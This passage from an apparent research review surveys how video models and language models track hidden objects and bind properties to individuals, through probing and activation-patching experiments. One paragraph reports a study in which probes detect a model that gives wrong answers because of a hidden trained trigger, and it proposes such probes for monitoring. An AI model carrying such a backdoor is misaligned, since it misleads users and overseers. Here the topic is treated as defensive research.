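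The projection also shows a trace of the hidden ball. For the moving ball, it was 0.43 after half a second, compared with 0.14 for the control and 0.87 for copying the last view. Measured above the control, the prediction kept about 40% of what copying would keep. The projection was still 0.33 after almost three seconds. When the ball left the frame as the band disappeared, the projection stayed within 0.03 of the control, so the trace depends on where the ball should be, not just on the model having seen a ball.

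A trace below the midpoint is hard to interpret because the network was trained with absolute error. Suppose an ideal predictor gives the ball a 40% chance of still being there. Predicting "absent" then gives an average error of 0.4, and predicting "present" gives 0.6. A prediction 43% of the way towards the ball gives 0.4 × 0.57 + 0.6 × 0.43 ≈ 0.49. The best choice is to predict "absent", so a network could score 0% even if it represents some chance that the ball is there. Xie and Alanwar say that settling how their measures relate to a network's expectations would require testing a predictor with known probabilities.

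### When most of the frame is missing

The main test also differs from training. V-JEPA 2 learned with masks that cover a region in every frame and hide about 90% of the video. The test leaves most of the frame visible and hides the band only from a certain moment on.

Xie and Alanwar therefore repeated the experiment with a region that was missing from every frame, and let the ball roll visibly for 2.1 seconds before it entered that region. ViT-H kept the ball in 52% of scenes one step after it entered and in 30% two steps after. When they also removed a random 90% of the remaining context, ViT-H kept the ball in 87–95% of scenes up to 1.1 seconds after it entered, compared with 2% for the control. The other two model sizes still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds.

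One explanation is that the predictor usually fills a gap from its surroundings at the same instant, and uses the past only when those surroundings are missing. Another test supports this. When the last four frames showed the ball again, the predictions changed only in the step just before it reappeared, where the share rose from 0% to 15%. But the masks can't be the whole explanation, because when Xie and Alanwar gave the predictor extra training on synthetic scenes, using only masks that cover a region in every frame, it kept the moving ball for 1.6 seconds.

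### Models that predict pixels or tokens

VideoMAE learns to reconstruct missing pixels. Its large version reconstructed the biggest ball for about 0.3 seconds, and its base versions didn't reconstruct it reliably even at the start. So predicting pixels doesn't solve the problem, at least in this older model.

Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts the next piece of a video using only what came before. Xie and Alanwar measured, in natural-log units, how much more probability the network assigned to a ball than to an empty box when the box opens. They subtracted the same measure for a control. A positive difference suggests that the network retained information about the ball.

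| Box | Time hidden | Compared with a box that never held a ball | Compared with a ball that left the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |

With only the first control, Cosmos would seem to remember the ball in every case. The second control shows that when the box moves, the network predicts a ball somewhere in the scene because one appeared earlier, but not particularly in the box. A network can handle the stationary box by encoding a location, but the moving box requires information that travels with it. Neither Cosmos nor V-JEPA 2 passed that test. The Cosmos results come from 30 scenes at a lower resolution than the model was trained on, and Xie and Alanwar can't explain why the last value is so negative.

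### Training the expectation in

Xie and Alanwar then trained the V-JEPA 2 predictor for 3,000 more steps, leaving the encoder unchanged. The training scenes included balls that entered a box which later opened. Afterwards, the predictor put the ball in the opened box in 100% of scenes at every delay up to 2.93 seconds, and in 0% of the controls with a moving box. The test scenes came from the same renderer as the training scenes, which makes the perfect score weaker evidence. With natural video as the background, the predictor put the ball in the box in 85–97% of scenes.

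They describe what the predictor learned as a *prior*, meaning an expectation that it starts from. Their evidence comes from repeating the original hidden-band test with the last four frames visible, showing that the ball was gone. The retrained predictor still put the ball in the gap in 65–100% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds. This isn't entirely wrong, because the empty frames don't show when the ball vanished. But for a predictor trained on natural video, with masks that begin partway through a clip and last until its end, the same frames reduced the share of scenes with a predicted ball at 0.8 seconds from 63% to 5%. The predictor trained on boxes passes the persistence test but does badly at revising its prediction when later frames show that the ball is gone.

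A similar problem appeared when Xie and Alanwar added a digital coin to videos of real open hands closing and reopening. Without any training on coin clips, the encoder mostly lost track of the coin once the hand closed. After they trained the predictor on clips with and without a coin, it predicted a coin in 75% of test clips where the coin was still in the hand, but also in every clip where the coin had been removed before the hand closed. It had apparently learned to predict a coin whenever the hand had held one earlier. Adding clips of removed coins and training the encoder as well fixed this on the held-out clips, but only three of those showed a removal.

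Training on natural video can also improve persistence. After another 16,000 steps of training the encoder and predictor with masks covering a region in every frame, the smallest model kept a hidden moving ball for 1.1–1.6 seconds, but it still didn't reliably keep a stationary one. With the masks that begin partway through a video, the predictor kept the ball, but mostly where it was last seen instead of where it would have rolled.

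### Why IntPhys scores don't follow

The released ViT-H scores 84.2% on IntPhys, although it loses track of a rolling ball almost immediately. Training with boxes raised the score to 93.3%. To test whether this gain came from remembering what was in the boxes, Xie and Alanwar trained other copies on similar scenes without practice at opening boxes. The objects moved normally in one set of scenes, stayed still in another, and each jumped to a random position in every frame in a third.

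| Extra training | IntPhys, two context frames | IntPhys, lowest surprise | Moving ball kept at 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | 3% |
| Objects move normally | 94.3% | 93.3% | 88% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 18% |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 58% |

The two benchmark columns use different scoring rules. One gives the network two frames of context, and the other takes the lowest surprise over several context lengths.

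None of the three copies reliably keeps track of a ball in a closed box, yet with two context frames the first two score at least as high as the copy trained on boxes. Training on scenes where nothing moves gives nearly the same score as training on normal motion, but leaves the network much worse at keeping track of a moving ball. Even training on randomly jumping objects raises the score by 4.5 points, so about half the gain may come from getting used to rendered scenes. The network trained on real hands distinguishes the coin cases but scores about 30% on IntPhys, well below chance.

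The "lowest surprise" column is less reliable. Garrido and colleagues used that rule, but Xie and Alanwar's implementation gives the released model 70.0%, compared with published scores of 87–98% for V-JEPA models. The mismatch between the benchmark and the hidden ball also appears with two context frames, so it doesn't depend on this column.

This weakens the conclusion that Garrido and colleagues drew from their 98% score. Training clearly taught V-JEPA something about how objects behave, because untrained networks fail the benchmark. But a high score doesn't show that the network keeps a state for a hidden object. The two studies tested different generations of the model, so the original V-JEPA may have handled hidden objects better.

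### A slot that can ignore the image

Xie and Alanwar didn't test a model with built-in memory for hidden objects, which would have shown how high their measure can go. Loci-Looped is a model of this kind, which Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*. It has slots with separate codes for an object's appearance and its position. At every frame it computes an observed code from the image and a predicted code from the previous frame, and combines them:

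new code = α × observed + (1 − α) × predicted.

The network learns to set the gate α for each slot. Suppose the predicted position of a hidden ball is 6, but the observed code wrongly gives 2 because the ball isn't in the image. With α = 0.25, the new position is 5, and the error builds up over time. With α = 0, the position stays at 6, and the slot can keep using its own predictions until the ball reappears. The gate can close completely (α = 0), and a training penalty favors keeping it closed.

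Traub and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 synthetic videos and tested it on scenes in which one or two objects cross behind a large screen. Of the objects that had a slot before they were hidden, it tracked 96.6% until they left the scene, compared with 3.2% for SAVi, the slot model for video. The figure was 7.4% for a version without the direct route for predicted codes, and 43.6% for a version whose gate simply followed how much of the object was visible. This is strong evidence that the learned gate matters, at least in these simple scenes.

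In some test videos, one of two objects never came out from behind the screen. The prediction error in its slot rose when the object should have reappeared, and rose more clearly when the screen fell over and revealed nothing. Until the screen fell, the slot tended to represent the object as still behind it. This is sensible, because an object that hasn't come out may well still be there. But hidden objects always reappeared in training, so the network had no examples from which to learn that one could disappear permanently.

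### The direction of an unseen object

Objects also go out of view when the camera turns away. In *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ten frozen models that had processed videos of real rooms. The probe received the model's vectors for a video and a description of an object that had been visible earlier, and had to predict the object's direction from the final camera position.

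Fast3R, a model for 3D reconstruction, had the lowest average error at 33°, though its training data included some of the test rooms. VideoMAE was next at 36°, then V-JEPA 2 at 45°, and the other seven models ranged from 56° to 71°. A random direction would be off by 90° on average, but a probe could do better than that just by learning which directions are common.

VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 do relatively well here, although both lost the hidden ball. The tasks are very different. Only the camera moves in the rooms, so if an object is straight ahead and the camera turns 100° left, the object is now 100° to the right. A model can work this out from the camera's movement and the object's old direction, without continuously tracking the object. Consistent with this, the models that did best were also those from whose vectors the camera's position could be read most accurately.

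The probe also recovers its information from the whole video, including the frames that show the object. Yin and colleagues encoded each video separately and don't claim that the models update a record as the camera moves.

### Video generators and the right cup

Researchers can also test persistence by asking a model to continue a video. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WROP, a benchmark built from 150 types of animated scene. Ninety test object permanence, and the other sixty test whether solid objects block, support and strike each other properly. A model receives the first half of a clip and a written prompt, and must generate what follows.

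Some of these scenes require tracking individual objects. In one, two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places, and each must reopen with its own object inside. In another, a ball is under the front cup of three identical cups on a turntable, and half a turn moves that cup to the back. Seedance 2.5, a commercial video generator, showed the turntable rotating correctly but then showed the wrong cup being lifted, the one now in the ball's original position. The number of objects can also change. When three balls rolled into a tunnel, Gemini Omni Flash, which edits the original clip frame by frame, ended up with four.

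Twenty people compared videos from 14 models in pairs, without knowing which model had made which. Two commercial models, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, tied for first with a rating of 1724. PWM-WROP, which Zhang and colleagues trained on 1.5 million clips of the benchmark's scene types, came third with 1680. The next-best model that directly extends a clip, Grok Imagine, was rated 1457. On this scale, a 223-point gap means the raters should prefer PWM-WROP to Grok Imagine about 78% of the time.

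It isn't clear how much of this lead comes from learning object permanence. The comparison didn't include the model that PWM-WROP started from, and the other models differ from PWM-WROP in architecture. PWM-WROP was also trained on the same 150 types of scene that appear in the test. The raters judged permanence together with natural motion and how well the video fitted the prompt, so their preferences don't measure permanence alone. The 361 comparisons were spread over 14 models and six groups of scenes, so the rankings for particular skills are based on very few judgments. For containers, where PWM-WROP ranked third, no model took part in more than about 14 comparisons.

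## Language models: keeping each individual's properties apart

Video models lose track of an object when a box closes over it. A language model has less trouble with an object that a text has stopped mentioning, because attention can return to any earlier word that is still in the input. The difficulty is returning to the right word. For example:

*Bob fills a jar with beer. Carla fills a cup with coffee.*

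When asked what Carla has, the model should answer "coffee". Both drinks are in the text, and Carla could plausibly have either, so something in the network has to connect coffee with Carla and beer with Bob. This is the simplest form of the binding question, because nothing changes over the course of the text.

### A shared tag for Bob and beer

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model gives Bob and beer one tag, or *binding ID*, and Carla and coffee another. To answer a question about Carla, it looks for the drink whose ID matches hers. In their account, an ID is a vector that the model adds to its code for the word:

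- activation at a person's name = f_E(name) + b_E(k)
- activation at a drink = f_A(drink) + b_A(k)

E stands for entity and A for attribute. The number k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second, and f is the part that depends on the word itself. The vectors b_E(0) and b_A(0) can differ as long as the network treats them as a match.

b_A(0) is hard to isolate, but the difference Δ = b_A(1) − b_A(0) is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second attribute over many texts and subtracted the average for the first attribute. The words vary from text to text, so their effects roughly cancel, leaving the difference between the IDs.

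They could then swap the IDs by adding Δ at one attribute and subtracting it at the other:

- beer: f_A(beer) + b_A(0) + Δ = f_A(beer) + b_A(1)
- coffee: f_A(coffee) + b_A(1) − Δ = f_A(coffee) + b_A(0)

Each drink keeps its own code, but beer now has the ID that goes with Carla. If the account is right, the model should answer that Carla has beer. Swapping the IDs of Bob and Carla should have the same effect, and doing both swaps at once should restore the original answers.

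Feng and Steinhardt ran this test on LLaMA-30b with texts about people and countries. In one text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They asked the model which city each person lives in. The table gives the model's accuracy, scored against the original text, so 0 means the answers switched completely.

| Edit | Question about first person | Question about second person |
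|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both swaps | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

This evidence is unusually clean because random directions had no effect here, whereas in the Sokoban experiments they worked about a third of the time. The text also never names the cities given as answers, so the swap must have changed which country the model used to reach its answer, not just which word it copied.

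The IDs also seem to transfer between tasks. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs and replaced them with ones estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with IDs from the same task, 0.80 with IDs from a task about fruit and 0.71 with IDs from one about coloured shapes, where chance is 0.33. IDs from a task with longer attributes, taken from biographies, reached only 0.47. The swaps worked in every sufficiently large model from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and better in larger models. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model binds in another way.

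Researchers tested new IDs in a smaller model, LLaMA-13b, by mixing existing ones in different proportions. Most mixtures worked as long as the two IDs used in a text were far enough apart. When the IDs were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two people. The model's ability to keep two individuals apart therefore depends on the distance between their IDs, and it can fail gradually.

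### First, second, third

In a text with one drink per person, the first person always goes with the first drink, so the binding IDs might just be a code for order of mention. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for such a code, which they call an *ordering ID*.

Researchers gave Llama2-7B texts describing seven objects in seven boxes, each followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in that sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. In the middle layers, the activations for the boxes were arranged along one of these directions in the order in which the text had introduced the boxes.

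Dai and colleagues then moved the activation along this direction in equal steps. In one text, the first box, Box Z, held coffee, and the other six held a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat, in that order. Without an edit, the model answered that Box Z contains the coffee. After one step the answer was the stone, and after two it was the map. After three it was still the map instead of the coat, and steps four to six gave the string, the watch and the meat. Dai and colleagues' explanation for the repeated map is that each ordering ID covers a range of values, so a step of fixed size can stay inside a range or skip one.

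An ordering ID is different from a token's position. Adding "I will find out that" to the start of the text moves every later word along by five places, but Box Z is still the first box. When Dai and colleagues added openings of different lengths, the value along the direction correlated strongly with the order and hardly at all with the length. Feng and Steinhardt had similarly found that the answers hardly changed when they altered the network's position codes so that the two people appeared to have swapped places in the text.

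The order code is also present when there is nothing to bind. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes were merely "scattered around", the correlation between the ordering IDs of an object and its box fell only slightly. So the direction mainly encodes order, and the model uses matching order as a sign of what belongs together.

This makes an ordering ID a poor equivalent of a name in logic. If the sentences about Bob and Carla swap places, Bob's ordering ID changes from first to second, although he is the same person. The ID is closer to a discourse referent, the entry created for each individual a text introduces, and it doesn't mark whether that individual is real, fictional or only supposed.

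### Several facts about one person

A person usually has more than one property. Suppose the text is "Bob fills a jar with beer and pays in cash. Carla fills a cup with coffee and pays by card." A single ordering ID would tie both beer and cash to Bob, but it wouldn't distinguish his drink from his payment method.

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found a code with two numbers, one for the individual and one for the relation. In this text, beer would be at [1, 1], cash at [1, 2], coffee at [2, 1] and card at [2, 2]. When they projected the activations of such words in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B onto two learned directions, the points formed a grid, with individuals along one axis and relations along the other.

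To test whether the models use the grid, they asked questions that give an example, here "Bob to beer, Carla to?" On their account, the model takes the relation number (1) from "beer" and the individual's number (2) from "Carla", and looks up the word at [2, 1], which is "coffee". If an edit raises the relation number at "beer" in the question from 1 to 2, the model should look up [2, 2] and answer "card". In Llama3-8B, such edits consistently lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the predicted one. Disturbing the words' activations along the two directions also made the answers much less accurate, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

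The grid is interesting because an internal referent has to bring all of an object's properties with it. If changing Carla's number in the question from 2 to 1 made the model give both Bob's drink and Bob's method of payment, the edit would have changed which person the question is about. Dai and colleagues changed the number for the individual as well as the number for the relation, and report that such edits change the answers systematically. The strongest evidence of an internal referent would be a single edit that redirects questions about every property.

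### Looking back twice

These two codes explain what the model matches, but not how the answer gets from an early word to the end of the text. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this route in Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. Their stories are longer versions of the one about Bob and Carla. Two people work in a restaurant, and each fills an opaque container with a drink. The model must then say what one of them believes a container holds.

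They found one pattern repeatedly and call it a *lookback*. It has four parts:

- The *source* is a piece of reference information, such as an ordering ID, at an early token.
- The *address* is a copy of the source at a token that holds something the model may need later.
- The *payload* is the information stored next to the address.
- The *pointer* is another copy of the source, at a later token.

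Attention compares the pointer with the available addresses and copies the payload from the one that matches. A lookback suits a network that reads from left to right, because the model processes the story before it receives the question. It can label information in place and fetch it when a question requires it.

For the question "What does Bob believe the jar contains?", Llama-3-70B goes through these steps:

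1. The tokens for Bob and the jar hold their ordering IDs, *first person* and *first container*. These are the source, and patching finds them in layers 20–34.
2. The token "beer" receives copies of both, which form an address. Next to them is the payload, beer's own ordering ID, *first drink*. Both are present in layers 33–38.
3. The question mentions Bob and the jar, so copies of their ordering IDs also reach the last token, by layer 34. They act as a pointer, which matches the address at "beer" and brings back *first drink*.
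4. *First drink* now acts as a pointer itself. It stays at the last token in layers 34–52. Between layers 52 and 56, it matches the ordering ID at "beer", and attention fetches the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call step 3 the *binding lookback* and step 4 the *answer lookback*. Both steps return to the same word, but an experiment supports the view that they are separate stages.

In the original story, Bob comes first with beer and Carla second with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, so the correct answer is "coffee". In a second story, Carla comes first, and her drink is tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations of the last token from the second story into the original. If these activations encoded the answer word itself, the model would output "tea". If they encoded "Carla's drink", it would output "coffee", her drink in the original story. If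 they encoded "the first drink", it would output "beer", which is wrong in both stories.

Patching any layer from 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", which neither story alone would produce. Patching layers after 56 made it answer "tea" in all 80 cases. The middle layers therefore carry an ordering ID, and the last layers carry the word.

They tested the address by reversing the order of a story's two sentences without changing any words. They then replaced each drink's activations in the original story with its activations from the reversed version. In layers 33–38, this made the model answer with the other person's drink. Editing the people and containers alone didn't change the answer, because it changed the address and the pointer together, so they still matched. The answer switched only when the researchers also froze the drink tokens, which kept the addresses as they were. This is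 the same logic as Feng and Steinhardt's double swap.

Each experiment uses 80 stories, all of which the model answered correctly, so the experiments explain how it gets answers right but don't measure how often it fails. Each story also has only two people, so "first" and "second" are enough to tell them apart.

### What Bob believes about Carla's cup

If nobody sees what anyone else does, the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown", and the prompt instructs the model to give that answer when a character is unaware. The lookback account suggests how the model might arrive at it. The address at "beer" is *first person, first container*, and the address at "coffee" is *second person, second container*. A pointer for Bob and the cup would be *first person, second container*, and neither drink has that address. On this view, the model has one set of drinks, each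 labelled with the person who poured it, and doesn't need a separate picture of the restaurant for each person.

The answer changes if the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions", because Bob should then know that the cup contains coffee, although he didn't fill it. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this. The sentence about observing produces a *visibility ID*, the source. One copy stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the later tokens as a pointer.

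To test this, they ran the model on a story in which Bob can't see Carla, and copied in its activations from a story in which he can. They checked where copying changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink.

| Tokens with copied activations | Layers where the answer changes |
|---|---|
| Sentence about observing | 10–23 |
| Question and answer | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, the two edits work only when made together. This would be expected if the model uses a lookback and matches the pointer to the address in these layers, because editing only one of them leaves them mismatched.

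It's less clear what the visibility lookback fetches. Prakash and colleagues think it fetches the ordering ID of the person Bob observes. The model could then use that ID to find the address for Carla and the cup when asked about Bob and the cup. But with only two people in each story, they can't distinguish this from other possibilities, such as a signal that simply means "the other person".

Beliefs in these stories are also simple. Nobody touches a drink again after pouring it, so a character's belief about a container is either right or missing. In the classic test of false belief, somebody moves an object while another person is away. The model then has to track that the person who left believes the object is in its old place while everyone else believes it is in the new one, which also requires the model to handle a change of state.

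### Longer lists

An ordering ID is enough to separate two people, but nearby IDs are easy to confuse, and a long list might push the IDs closer together. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of 3 to 20 groups and found that models retrieve the answer in three ways at once. Suppose the text says that Bob has beer, Carla coffee, Dan milk and Erin tea, and the question is what Carla has.

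- The *positional* mechanism carries "second group". This is essentially the ordering ID.
- The *lexical* mechanism carries "Carla", and finds the drink that goes with that name.
- The *reflexive* mechanism carries a pointer to the word "coffee" itself, which the model picked up earlier through the name "Carla".

The last one is useful for answering the question "Who has the coffee?" Each token in these models can only draw on earlier ones, so the earlier word "Carla" can't hold any information about the coffee for the lexical mechanism to match. But when the model reads "coffee", it can store a pointer there back to "Carla", then follow that pointer to answer the question.

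Normally, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of texts like these:

- Original: Bob has beer, Carla coffee, Dan milk, Erin tea. What does Erin have?
- Second text: Carla has beer, Bob milk, Dan coffee, Erin tea. What does Bob have?

The researchers copied the activations of the last token from the second text into the original, just before the layer that retrieves the answer. If those activations encode "second group", the model would answer coffee. If they encode "Bob", it would answer beer, and if they encode a pointer to "milk", it would answer milk. The original answer was tea, so each possibility leads to a different answer.

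With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position, which suggests that the positional information was imprecise there. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more precise and contributed most in the middle. The positional mechanism became less reliable for the middle groups as the list grew longer. The pattern appeared in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and across ten tasks in the two models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested most widely.

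They summarised the results in a formula for the score of group i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r].

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The first term is a bell curve centered on p, and the curve is wider when p is in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of a single group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights to Gemma-2-2b and compared the predicted probabilities with Gemma's own, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Each group in this task had three items, and the columns show which item was the answer.

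| Mechanisms in the formula | First item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, blurred | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal chance for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the score of 0.95 for all three mechanisms together and the average of 0.44 for exact position alone, which they call the prevailing view. This comparison is a little unfair to position, because a formula that puts all the probability on one group gets no credit for near misses and scores worse than one that gives every group an equal chance. The blurred version of position, which averages about 0.76, is a fairer comparison. Adding the other two mechanisms still clearly improves the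 score. In the table, the reflexive mechanism matters most when the answer comes first in its group, as expected from the left-to-right argument.

The researchers also inserted filler sentences between the groups. The pattern changed little at first, but with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one carried almost no information about the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts. It also means that keeping all the words available doesn't guarantee persistence, because the codes that lead back to them can become too imprecise to use.

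Their texts never give two individuals the same name. A text with two people called Bob would be the closest equivalent of the two identical red balls. The name alone couldn't identify the right drink, so the model would have to rely on order or on a description such as "the Bob with the jar".

### Reading out statements about individuals

If the model's codes show which property goes with which person, researchers should be able to read whole statements from its activations. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces a tool for this, the *propositional probe*. When the model reads "Bob lives in Peru", the probe should output LivesIn(Bob, Peru), which looks much like a line from a logical model.

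There are too many possible statements to train a probe for each one, so Feng and colleagues built statements from parts. They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 that follows instructions, and texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Separate linear probes detect names, countries, occupations and foods. For each country detected, the method picks the name whose activation best matches the country's.

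The match depends on the binding IDs. If x is the activation at a name and y is the activation at a country, the score is roughly xᵀHy, where H is a matrix that should make the score high only when the two IDs belong together. Like the probe for image patches that belong to one object, the score multiplies the activations instead of adding them.

Feng and colleagues found H by erasing the binding and testing which changes to the activations restore it. They moved the IDs of both pairs to their midpoint, so the model can only guess who lives where and is right half the time. They then nudged the name's activation in one direction and the country's in another. If the two directions match, the right answers become more likely. H records how much each combination of directions increases that likelihood. The advantage is that H can reflect how the model itself compares IDs, including IDs that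 don't occur in the training texts.

The probes were trained only on simple template sentences, then tested on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. The score was the number of statements shared by the probe's list and the true list, divided by the number of distinct statements across both lists. This is a strict test of binding because each text has only six true statements, so a probe that swaps the two countries but gets everything else right shares four statements out of eight and scores 0.5. On the stories and translations, the probes came within 10% of the score from prompting the model for the facts.

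Feng and colleagues tested three cases where the model's answer departs from the text: misleading instructions in the prompt, a hidden trigger that the model had been trained to respond to with wrong answers, and gender bias. In all three, the decoded statements were more faithful to the text than the model's answers. The researchers conclude that a model often encodes the facts correctly but doesn't answer faithfully. The probes could therefore be useful for monitoring, since a mismatch between the statements and the answer would be a warning.

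The result is less surprising when the misleading instruction comes after the story, because the probes read activations at the words of the story, and a later instruction can't affect those. It is more surprising for the hidden trigger, because the training that created the trigger could also have changed how the model encodes the story. The probes don't show whether the model uses these statements when it gives a wrong answer.

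A statement like LivesIn(Bob, Peru) also says less than its form suggests. The probe detects that Peru goes with Bob, and adds "LivesIn" because Peru is a country. The method doesn't distinguish "Bob lives in Peru" from "Bob has never lived in Peru" or "Bob has just left Peru". In Karttunen's terms, it could record a car for someone who has just said they don't have one. Feng and colleagues list changes of state as a next step. In that setting, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes? (2026)* found no consistent record of the whole situation at the final token.

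## Language models: updating when objects are moved, swapped or removed

In the stories about Bob and Carla, the model never has to change whatever links the beer to Bob. If Bob and Carla swap containers, the model has to revise what it has stored, or at least account for the swap when it answers.

### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a test of this that most later studies use in some form. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to twelve operations that put in, remove or move objects. The model has to state what a box contains at the end. Here is a version with three boxes:

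*The coin is in Box 0, the lamp is in Box 1, the ring and the cup are in Box 2. Put the key into Box 1. Remove the cup from Box 2. Move the coin in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the*

| After | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description | coin | lamp | ring, cup |
| Putting in the key | coin | lamp, key | ring, cup |
| Removing the cup | coin | lamp, key | ring |
| Moving the coin | nothing | lamp, key, coin | ring |

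The right answer combines information from three sentences. Some questions are much easier because no operation affects the box, so the model can copy the answer from the description. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) count those cases separately in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*.

Of the models that Kim and Schuster tested without extra training, only the GPT-3.5 models, whose training data included a lot of computer code, could track the changes. The researchers concluded that training on text alone doesn't bring out this ability, but newer evidence suggests that this was too pessimistic. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) uses natural stories instead of boxes, and finds the ability in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Large enough models did better than people. The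 earlier failures may therefore have been due as much to the format of the task as to poor tracking.

Long series of changes are still difficult for some fairly large models. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B two worked examples and then tested how well it tracked what was in different boxes. It listed a box's exact contents 91% of the time after one operation on that box, but only 57% after seven.

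### Rewriting the record, or working it out later

A model could update its record after each operation, so that it always has the latest row of the table. Or it could keep the original description and the list of operations, and work out the contents of Box 1 only when asked. Both methods would give the same answers if they worked perfectly.

In most current language models, each token draws only on earlier ones, so a later sentence about removing a cup can't alter what the model stored at the word "cup" in the original description. To reflect the change, the model would have to store a new record at later tokens, such as the full stop after the sentence describing each operation.

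Some older models, such as BART and T5, don't have this restriction, because every token in their encoder can draw on the whole text, including what comes after it. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) gave these models texts about beakers of coloured liquid. Each text stated what every beaker contained at first, then described draining, pouring and mixing. They used a linear probe to predict a beaker's final contents from the encoder's representations of the words that described its initial contents. The probe was right for about 75% of beakers, compared with 65% on an untrained network and 63% for assuming that nothing had changed. It got every beaker right in at most 14% of texts.

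That margin is modest, but editing the models' vectors gave stronger evidence. Li, Nye and Andreas used two texts, one ending with an instruction that emptied the first beaker and the other with one that emptied the second. They took the vectors for the second beaker's description from the text where it was emptied and put them into the other text. If those vectors encode the current state, the model should now treat both beakers as empty. T5's next instructions were consistent with both being empty 75% of the time, compared with at most 38% without the edit. For BART, the figures were 58% and 20%.

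So these encoders kept an updated record of each beaker, stored roughly where the text first described it. Models that read only from left to right would have to track the changes differently.

### Looking for the contents of every box

Tang and colleagues looked for such a record in left-to-right models by training linear probes on the activations at the final "the", just before the model names an object. *Global* probes predicted each object's location, either one of the seven boxes or none. *Local* probes predicted only whether the object was in the box named in the question. If the model keeps a complete record, both kinds should work, since the record would be there whichever box the question is about.

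In CodeLlama-13B, a model with extra training on code, the global probes stayed below 0.3 on objects that the text mentions, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The 0.9 is only slightly better than a probe would score by always answering "not there". With seven boxes, roughly one mentioned object in seven is in the box in question, so that probe would be right about 86% of the time. The local probes' recall and precision are more informative. They found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed in the box were really there. The model apparently has usable information about the box, but a linear probe recovers only part of it.

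The failure of the global probes is also weaker evidence than it seems. A linear probe can miss information stored in another format, as happened with black and white discs in Othello. The model could also store the record at a different token. Tang and colleagues checked one such place, the box numbers in the operation sentences, where a model that updates as it reads might store a box's new contents. Probes there found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they reported were actually in it.

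Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model replays the operations one at a time, from layer to layer, at the last token. If it did, the contents before the final operation should be easiest to read in earlier layers, and the final contents in later ones. Instead, both were readable in about the same layers, though the earlier contents were read less accurately. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once the question specifies the box.

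### Adding an object

To see how the model handles "Put the key into Box 1", Tang and colleagues traced the attention *heads* involved. Each layer has several heads, and each head does its own matching and copying. The researchers replaced the output of individual heads with their output on a text with other objects, and recorded how much this lowered the probability of the right answer. They found a chain of four steps:

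1. At the box number in the sentence about the key, early heads store the key's place in the order of mention.
2. At the same box number in the question, heads in the middle layers attend back to the earlier number and fetch that place.
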